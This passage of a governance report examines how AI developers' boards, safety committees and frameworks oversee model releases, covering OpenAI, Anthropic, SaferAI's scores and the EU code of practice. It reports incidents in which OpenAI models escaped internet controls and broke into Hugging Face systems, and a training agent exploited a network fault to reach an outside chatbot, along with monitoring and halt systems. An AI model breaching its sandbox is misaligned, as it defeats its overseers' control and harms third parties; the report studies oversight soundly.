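Even where the duty applies, it requires little of directors. A committee that meets four times a year, reads superficial reports and approves every release has probably satisfied it. The duty doesn't oblige the board to set a risk tolerance. But it gives directors a personal reason to put safety on the agenda and to record what they asked. Since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, executives have owed a similar duty within their own areas, so a chief risk officer who hides a warning from the board could also be liable.

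### How many boards have given AI to a committee?

In 2025, the accounting firm EY read the annual filings of about 80 of the 100 largest US companies by revenue. It found that 40% told investors that at least one board committee oversaw AI, up from 11% a year earlier. The share that mentioned AI when describing how the board oversees risk rose from 16% to 48%.

EY sells advice to boards, but anyone can check its count against the filings. The filings don't show what happens in the meetings, however. A company can add "artificial intelligence" to its audit committee's list of subjects without spending more time on it, and some boards that disclosed nothing in 2024 may already have been discussing AI. The one-year jump probably reflects new wording as well as new oversight. These are also very large companies, most of which use AI but don't develop it.

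The National Association of Corporate Directors' 2025 survey of public companies, which relied on directors' answers rather than filings, found that 62% of boards regularly discussed AI, but only 27% had written AI governance into a committee's charter. Directors who answer such surveys may be more diligent than those who don't, so the true figures could be lower. The gap between the two figures matters more than either one because, without AI governance in a charter, no particular director is responsible for noticing if the board stops receiving reports on AI.

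### OpenAI: can the safety committee stop a release?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later. Employees had revolted and investors had applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

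OpenAI's directors had the legal right to act, because they sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled the business and investors could not vote them out. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and the directors could not run the company without its staff. The directors also explained very little. Schuett notes reports that they felt Altman had withheld important information from them, but warns that many details are not public and finds it hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed. An internal audit might have produced documented findings that the directors could show the employees, though those findings might equally have shown that the directors were mistaken.

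OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the committee became independent, with Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, as its chair. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors.

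OpenAI also signed an agreement with California's attorney general under which the non-profit's committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. An internal staff group first assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough, and the committee can still stop the release after that.

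This makes it unusually clear who can say no. Few boards put such a power in writing, and the committee can use it without dismissing anyone, which makes a repeat of November 2023 less likely. It is less clear that the committee would use it. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this overlap. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board as a non-voting observer.

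The agreement might not last. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it because the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### Anthropic: a trust, a board and seven founders

Anthropic set out to build outside control into its share structure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who had advised the company, describes the trust as a new body of experts that would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. Anthropic tied the growth of this power to dates and to the amount of money it raised. The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

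The share offering of November 2026 added a second centre of control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders among others | General matters, one vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
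| T | The trust | Only the election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires it |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' single F share decides who fills the other three seats. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the F share follows the split among the A shares if most of the founders can't agree. The F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. Public shareholders therefore can't prevent a release or force one by electing a more impatient board.

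None of these votes is about releasing a model. Under Anthropic's policy, Sharma explains, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risks that other companies' systems already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an earlier version of the policy, under which both had to approve the report if the decision rested even partly on that argument. This is a sensible place for a veto, since every developer can use the same excuse. However, someone in management has to recognise that the report relies on the argument before either body can vote.

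For any other release, the board would have to intervene on its own initiative. It has the authority to do so, because under Delaware law the board directs the business and can give the chief executive orders. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit requirement that release decisions go to the board. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee the models, but it has only two members and so no majority if they disagree. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names them as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

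The trust's majority on the board is also less secure than it sounds. One of its four seats was empty in October 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors the trust had elected and three others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so if the trust's three directors had voted to hold back a model and the others had voted to release it, Amodei would have decided.

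The trust cannot order a halt by itself. It could replace its directors with people who would, but finding and electing them takes time, and customers may be using a model within days. The trust has had better information since April 2026. Anthropic must now brief the trustees regularly, and they can request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Such a review gives the trust a source of information other than management, which is much of what internal audit would give a board.

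In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders can hardly defend it, because to enforce its terms in court they need at least 10% of the relevant votes, held continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit. KSL reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which such a stake could cost up to $150 billion. An ordinary shareholder could still sue under the duty of oversight, because Delaware law sets no minimum holding for such a claim.

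OpenAI's safety committee has more formal power over a single release than Anthropic's trust, which is better protected from investors. Each company could copy the other's advantage without changing its ownership. Anthropic's board could give its safety committee an explicit right to halt a release, and OpenAI could bar all members of its safety committee from sitting on the board of the business.

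### Do directors have the expertise, time and independence?

A committee overseeing AI risk needs some technical knowledge, because otherwise its members can't tell whether an answer is good or only sounds good. Most directors can't judge whether a test of a model's chemical weapons risk was any good. Kolter brings technical knowledge to OpenAI's committee, but Anthropic's trust has had trouble with this. In October 2026 its four trustees were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

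But much of the work is not technical. None of the testers in the chemistry company's first test was a chemist, and any director could have found this flaw by asking who they were. Someone who has run a drug company has spent years deciding whether trial results justify putting a product on the market, and knows how badly its developers want the answer to be yes. For the technical work, a committee can hire advisers, provided it chooses them itself.

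Time is a harder problem. A committee that meets four times a year for three hours has 12 hours in total. If it spends half of them on presentations, it has six hours for about three major releases, along with security, incidents and the internal auditors' findings. Longer meetings would help a little, but it would help more to send the papers a week early, use the meetings for questions, and set triggers for what needs attention between meetings. An AI developer could also pay its committee chair to work two or three days a week, as some large banks do. The chair would then know much more about the models, but might gradually become another executive.

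Directors can lack independence even when they have no formal conflict of interest. They often owe their seats to the founders, like the people they work with and own shares that fall in value when a launch is delayed. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier says could either preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. The stock exchange's rules also don't require Anthropic's nominating committee to be independent, and the company has put Daniela Amodei on it.

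Members of a safety committee would find it easier to refuse a release if they had fixed terms, were paid in cash, or could be removed only by the trust or the foundation. Outsiders still can't see whether members ever refuse, because, as Aprill points out, companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. Each year, a developer could report how many releases its committee reviewed, how many it delayed or sent back for more tests, and how often the chief executive overruled an objection, without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker.

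## Do AI developers' own frameworks fill the gaps?

A safety committee can hold managers to the company's rules only if the company has written some. The leading AI developers have published theirs in developer frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. A company can make its own rules more specific than NIST's by naming the officer who signs off on a release and the test result that would stop it, but it can also omit these details or change them later.

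### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, and three of them had helped write the method that the criteria come from, which links a risk tolerance to required safeguards. All twelve companies had promised to publish a framework at or after the 2024 Seoul summit. Six others that made the promise, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one.

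The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, 25% for sparse details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and up to 100% for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may". Two researchers scored the frameworks, two more checked the scores for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

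| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

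The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion would score 54%. It would reach 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis, the group that includes limits on risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow risk committees and audits from banks and power stations, while good ways to set and apply a risk limit for AI may not exist yet. If they are right, a developer could fill the gaps in executive accountability and board oversight fairly quickly by copying others, but not the gap in thresholds.

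### Limits, officers and boards in the scores

None of the twelve companies stated a risk threshold with both a severity and a likelihood. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, at 22%. Two companies did quantify severity. xAI set it at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Neither said how likely such a disaster would have to be before the company stopped, so under xAI's wording a one in ten chance of 101 deaths is no different from a one in ten million chance.

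The companies did better on capability thresholds, though most relied on undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI was more exact about AI that improves AI. One of its thresholds is a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. None of the twelve companies stated how well its safeguards against misuse had to work, whereas the invented chemistry company requires its filter to stop at least 75% of attempts.

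The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and no other company scored above 25%. Microsoft scored highest on naming risk owners, also at 75%, because it delegates decisions about risk to designated senior executives. No company described a central risk function that coordinates all its risk management. NVIDIA came closest, scoring 50% for its teams, but it did not explain their exact roles.

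Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's ordinary internal audit. However, Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors examine the risks or only check that staff followed the procedure.

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on board committees. OpenAI's committee can demand reports from managers, and its board can reverse managers' decisions. Naver leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved the policy and received reports but had no dedicated committee, though it has since set one up. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic also scored 75% on a separate criterion for oversight from outside the board, because of its trust. Ten companies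 scored zero on that criterion.

The researchers marked down promises like xAI's that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are serious enough, since nobody could ever show that xAI had broken it. They rewarded promises like that of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which commits to "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework". G42 would break that promise if a year passed without an audit.

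### What a score can't show

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, so the scores don't show whether companies follow them. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. A company with careful staff and a short policy can score worse than one with a long policy that nobody follows. The scores also reflect whether a company has a rule, not how good the rule is, so a developer can earn points for a capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

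Promises are also easier to make for companies with less capable models. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five developers the researchers counted as leading the field. Naver scored 90% for its board committee, but that is little evidence of how the committee would act if it had to hold back a model worth billions.

Scores also depend on judgement, and the choice of criteria can affect them more than the marking does. In this study Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard that covers what companies do as well as their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. SaferAI disclosed a possible conflict of interest, because it had helped G42 to write the framework that came third.

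The standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which developed their methods over decades and after many accidents. The researchers call it aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean it does a third of what is necessary, and nobody knows whether a company with 80% would be safe. Comparing companies on a single point, such as who has an internal audit, is more useful than comparing their totals.

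### Thresholds and decision-makers at six developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their policies a good deal since the study, so the table gives their newer rules. For the other four companies, it gives the 2025 versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

| Company | Threshold | Who decides | What the board sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Levels of ability, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Each risk report, after those two approve it; in some cases the board must approve it too |
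| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels of ability, plus three tiers in a newer document | Senior leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A safety committee oversees the decisions and can halt a release |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model brings a heightened risk of severe harm | An "appropriate governance function" that it does not name | Little or nothing stated |
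| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" one of its listed disaster scenarios | A leadership team | Little or nothing stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Not clearly stated | Little or nothing stated |
| Microsoft | Levels of risk based on a model's abilities | Senior executives with delegated authority | Little or nothing stated |

Five of the six use capability thresholds or something close to them. xAI's figure is an amount of harm, so its staff would have to estimate the damage a model might do before applying the figure. Meta's threshold covers only models that "uniquely" enable an attack, so it does not apply if a rival has already released a model that enables the same attack, however dangerous both models are.

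### Anthropic: one officer with several jobs

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now. It recommends that every frontier developer be able to make a strong argument that people who use or steal its models will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, and the policy does not quantify "significantly".

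One of Anthropic's thresholds is much more exact. The company considers AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at within a factor of five of the current cost. It also counts the threshold as crossed if one year brings AI progress that would otherwise have taken two, and automation is a plausible cause.

Besides approving releases with the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, ensures it has enough resources, interprets its unclear wording, and handles staff complaints that someone has broken it. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from an earlier version whether this was a first-line or second-line job, and in the current version it is both. The chief risk officer that critics asked NIST for would challenge the people who approve a release, but the Responsible Scaling Officer is one of those people and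 can hardly challenge the decision from outside. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting staff take complaints to another executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer go to at least one director.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each model. The chief executive and the officer approve it and then pass it to the board and the trust, along with criticism from other staff. So directors usually learn the reasons for a decision after managers have made it. The board also hears each quarter about alleged breaches of the policy. About once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe, so its review covers roughly half of what an internal auditor would do.

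The reports come closer to a statement of risk than most of the 2025 frameworks did. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misaligned models as numbered claims, for example that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". A director can question each claim separately, which is harder to do with a general assurance that a model is safe. But one director could read "very unlikely" as one in 20 and another as one in 10,000. The report also includes a review of the assessment, written by Claude, the company's own model.

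### OpenAI: two frameworks and a series of pauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires the company not to release a model with a High level of dangerous ability until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends these safeguards.

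In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) says the older document remains the foundation of its approach. The new document defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the older one refers to thousands of victims. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as severe only under the new document. OpenAI acknowledges that the two may use different definitions.

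In the newer document, OpenAI writes that it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't say what probability of harm it would accept. It omitted this in 2025 too, although the method it now describes could include such a figure. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

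This document assigns responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU, and the Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. A regulator can tell from this which company to fine but not which executive would have to explain a bad decision.

An incident in July 2026 tested these arrangements. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rules about releases could not have stopped the model mainly responsible, because it was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

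In August, OpenAI found that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that this finding and the July break-in together led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that it put its largest planned training run on hold. The capability threshold therefore contributed to a delay, although its separate effect can't be determined because the break-in also played a part.

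A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an AI agent in training found a fault in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking.

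During that pause OpenAI published new guidelines for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that the arguments can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

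The rules OpenAI described in November go further than either framework in specifying when someone must decide. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The review before staff use matters because a model at that stage can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 adds that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. It also reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage and that the safety committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether the group checks every decision or only some.

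OpenAI can also now stop a model quickly. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, or if the system itself fails. The halt no longer depends on each researcher remembering to build a stop function into a program. But a faster halt does not shorten the time staff take to decide. In September, they had known of the problem for more than two hours before the job stopped. To shorten any part of that time they spent deliberating, the company needs a rule about who may stop a job without asking anyone else.

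### Have revisions weakened the commitments?

Critics say developers weaken their promises as they become harder to keep. Stelling and colleagues could test this on two companies that revised their frameworks during the study, and found weaker wording in both.

xAI's version of February 2025 committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards. In August's version the company only "may" give outside testers fuller copies of what it publishes. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and this too became "may". The most troubling change concerns the thresholds themselves. xAI's draft had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking, and the final framework in August no longer included them. The order of events doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a limit that disappears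 once a model has passed it gives no protection.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI research with "substantially accelerating" it. Version 2.0 had named three internal councils involved in decisions, and the new version named none. The new version also allowed managers to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk beyond that already posed by competitors' models. Google DeepMind did not publish reasons for these changes alongside the new text, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had learned something or wanted more discretion. Its internal practice may not have changed.

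Two companies are too few to show that revisions usually weaken frameworks, and the best-known change came from a third, Anthropic. GovAI explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a set of more flexible responses.

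Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, a close race in which some rivals are careless.

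Later changes went in different directions. In April 2026, the trust gained its power to request outside reviews. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance could see the complete reports. Anthropic then narrowed this group to at least 200 people because some of the material had become too sensitive. Other staff still receive a version with few cuts.

The July revision also clarified the threshold for automated research. If AI tools double the speed of research while other obstacles halve it, progress continues at its old pace, and Anthropic would not regard the threshold as crossed, because such a trend is more likely to continue steadily than to speed up. A critic could reply that AI would already be doing an enormous share of the work, and crossing this threshold can oblige Anthropic to have outsiders review its risk report. This debate is possible only because Anthropic publishes a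 list of its changes with the reasons for them.

### The companies' case for flexibility

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy. Stelling and colleagues note a similar warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

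The companies also argue that the science changes too fast for detailed rules. Anthropic once required a full assessment of its models every three months, but lengthened the interval to six after finding that frequent testing took staff time away from improving the tests. It had also expected its board to approve tests in advance, but gave this up because the most accurate tests changed too often. The argument is fair for tests but less persuasive for limits, since a board can approve the amount of risk it will accept and leave the choice of test to specialists.

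Competition is a good reason for a company not to promise to stop while its rivals continue, but it doesn't justify being vague. A company could state the level of risk it considers acceptable, admit when it exceeds that level, and explain why it is going ahead. Anthropic has adopted part of this approach by promising to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Competition also doesn't explain why Google DeepMind stopped naming its councils, since a rival gains nothing from knowing which committee reviews a model.

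A company can also keep some flexibility without lowering its standard when competitors lower theirs, by measuring risk against a baseline from a fixed date. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of these weapons, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A competitor's careless release therefore doesn't make the next model look safer, as it could under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, which has no fixed date.

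Anthropic also sets itself public goals and reports whether it has met them. One goal was to develop an internal method of bypassing its own filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. This is weaker evidence than an outside audit because Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Still, the goal had a deadline and a standard that the company could have visibly failed to meet.

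Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced AI models on 30 November 2026, nine months after it gave up its promise to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company did so to let its safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Supporters of flexibility can cite the pause to argue that a company does not need a binding rule to act with care, but Dario Amodei announced it in an essay, and a decision that rests on the chief executive's judgement can end the same way. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. If the framework specifies what evidence would make Anthropic slow down and who besides the chief executive could order a slowdown, it will restore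 much of what the company removed in February.

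## What does the EU code of practice require?

Developers can change their own policies at any time, but those that offer their most capable models in the EU also have legal duties. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers general-purpose models and sets stricter duties for those with **systemic risk**. Systemic risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the European market. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

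Under Article 55, the provider of such a model, usually its developer, must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers and thieves. The article doesn't mention risk thresholds, boards or executives.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers thresholds, board oversight and executive accountability. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that providers can follow the code to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Only one of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, deals with systemic risk.

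Under the act, a company that follows official EU technical standards is presumed to comply, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that following the code brings no such presumption. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could therefore still find that a signatory has not complied.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

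Under Commitment 4 of the chapter, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them in a safety framework. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Critics unsuccessfully asked NIST to add loss of control and manipulation, among other risks, to its profile.

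For each of the four systemic risks, the company defines "systemic risk tiers" based on what the model can do. It may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. A tier is therefore a capability threshold that may also include a risk threshold. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company also outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them.

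The hypothetical chemistry company might define its first tier as a model that could save a trained chemist a few weeks of work, and its second as a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. At the second tier, its filter would have to block at least 75% of attempts to get help.

The company must then add a safety margin to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed something, or that users find a way around the safeguards. The code does not specify how large the margin must be. The chemists' final test showed, with 95% confidence, that the filter stops at least 88% of attempts. That is enough evidence for the filter to pass if the company's margin raises the minimum from 75% to 85%, but not if it raises the minimum to 90%.

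The company judges each risk separately and then the overall systemic risk, so it can't ignore how several small risks add up. But it may express its estimates in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely", which can't be added together.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have found its risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, signatories must improve the safeguards, repeat the assessment and, as necessary, restrict, withhold or recall the model before proceeding. This is much firmer than xAI's statement that it "may" shut a system down.

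The measure also applies before release, so it might have covered the research model behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that the act excludes models they keep in-house.

Anthropic has dropped its own promise to pause, but as a signatory of the code it is still committed not to proceed when a model's risks are unacceptable. Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition, but Anthropic writes the criteria for which risks are unacceptable and could try to include such an exception in them.

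### Who is responsible for what

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The table shows the arrangement that the code describes for larger companies.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who has it | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | Board oversight |
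| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers below them | Executive accountability |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk owners, including through risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development | Executive accountability |
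| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's risk processes are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, supported by an audit function and, where appropriate, outsiders | Board oversight |

The code uses the term "management body" because company law varies between countries. The body's supervisory function is to oversee the executives' decisions, and its executive function is to set the strategy and run the company day to day. Large German companies have a separate board for each function. In a US company, the closest equivalents are the board of directors and the senior executives.

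This is the Three Lines Model with a board committee above it. It includes the committee, separate risk officer and internal audit function that critics wanted in NIST's profile.

Under Measure 8.2, the management body must oversee whether the people with risk responsibilities get enough staff, money, computing power and information. This should make it harder to appoint a chief risk officer without any power. Under Measure 8.3, the company promotes a healthy risk culture, for example by using incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and banning retaliation against staff who report risks to the authorities.

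The arrangement in the table is optional. A company that adopts all of it, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. Other companies may divide the responsibilities to suit their own structure, and for them the code mentions internal auditors only "if available". A company without internal audit therefore doesn't get the presumption, but it hasn't necessarily broken its commitment.

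Small and medium-sized companies can get the presumption with simpler arrangements. One director may oversee the risks in place of a committee, and the board may review the company's processes itself. This makes the code workable for start-ups. The duties depend on the model, so a laboratory of fifty people with a dangerous model must still meet them, but the laboratory may have weaker checks than a large company with an equally dangerous model.

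The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1 because the need for clarification is greatest there, and it includes a detailed checklist.

### What the provider still decides

The most important decision left to the provider is how much risk to accept. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words rather than numbers, so two companies could use the same word for very different risks. Each would have to explain to the AI Office why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. The office can question the explanation, but the code sets no figure to compare it with.

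The code addresses the threshold gap by requiring a procedure. A company must write down its criteria, show them to a regulator and stop if a model fails them. NIST's profile doesn't commit companies to any of these steps. The requirements should make it harder for a company to change a limit quietly. Each time it revises its framework, it must also log what changed and why. Google DeepMind did not publish such a log when it loosened its framework in 2025.

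The code also omits many of the rules a company needs when its executives disagree. It doesn't specify who makes the final decision to release a model, whether the chief risk officer can suspend a launch, or whether the board must approve the risk tiers. A framework takes effect once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The code also sets no minimum number of committee meetings.

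The company sends the AI Office a report on each model by the day of release, but the office doesn't approve models in advance. The report gives the company's reasons for proceeding, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and how it made the decision. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send most of the report up to 15 business days later, but the reasons are still due by the day of release.

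The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore tell the AI Office which executive is responsible for a risk without telling the public.

### Is the code too weak or too heavy?

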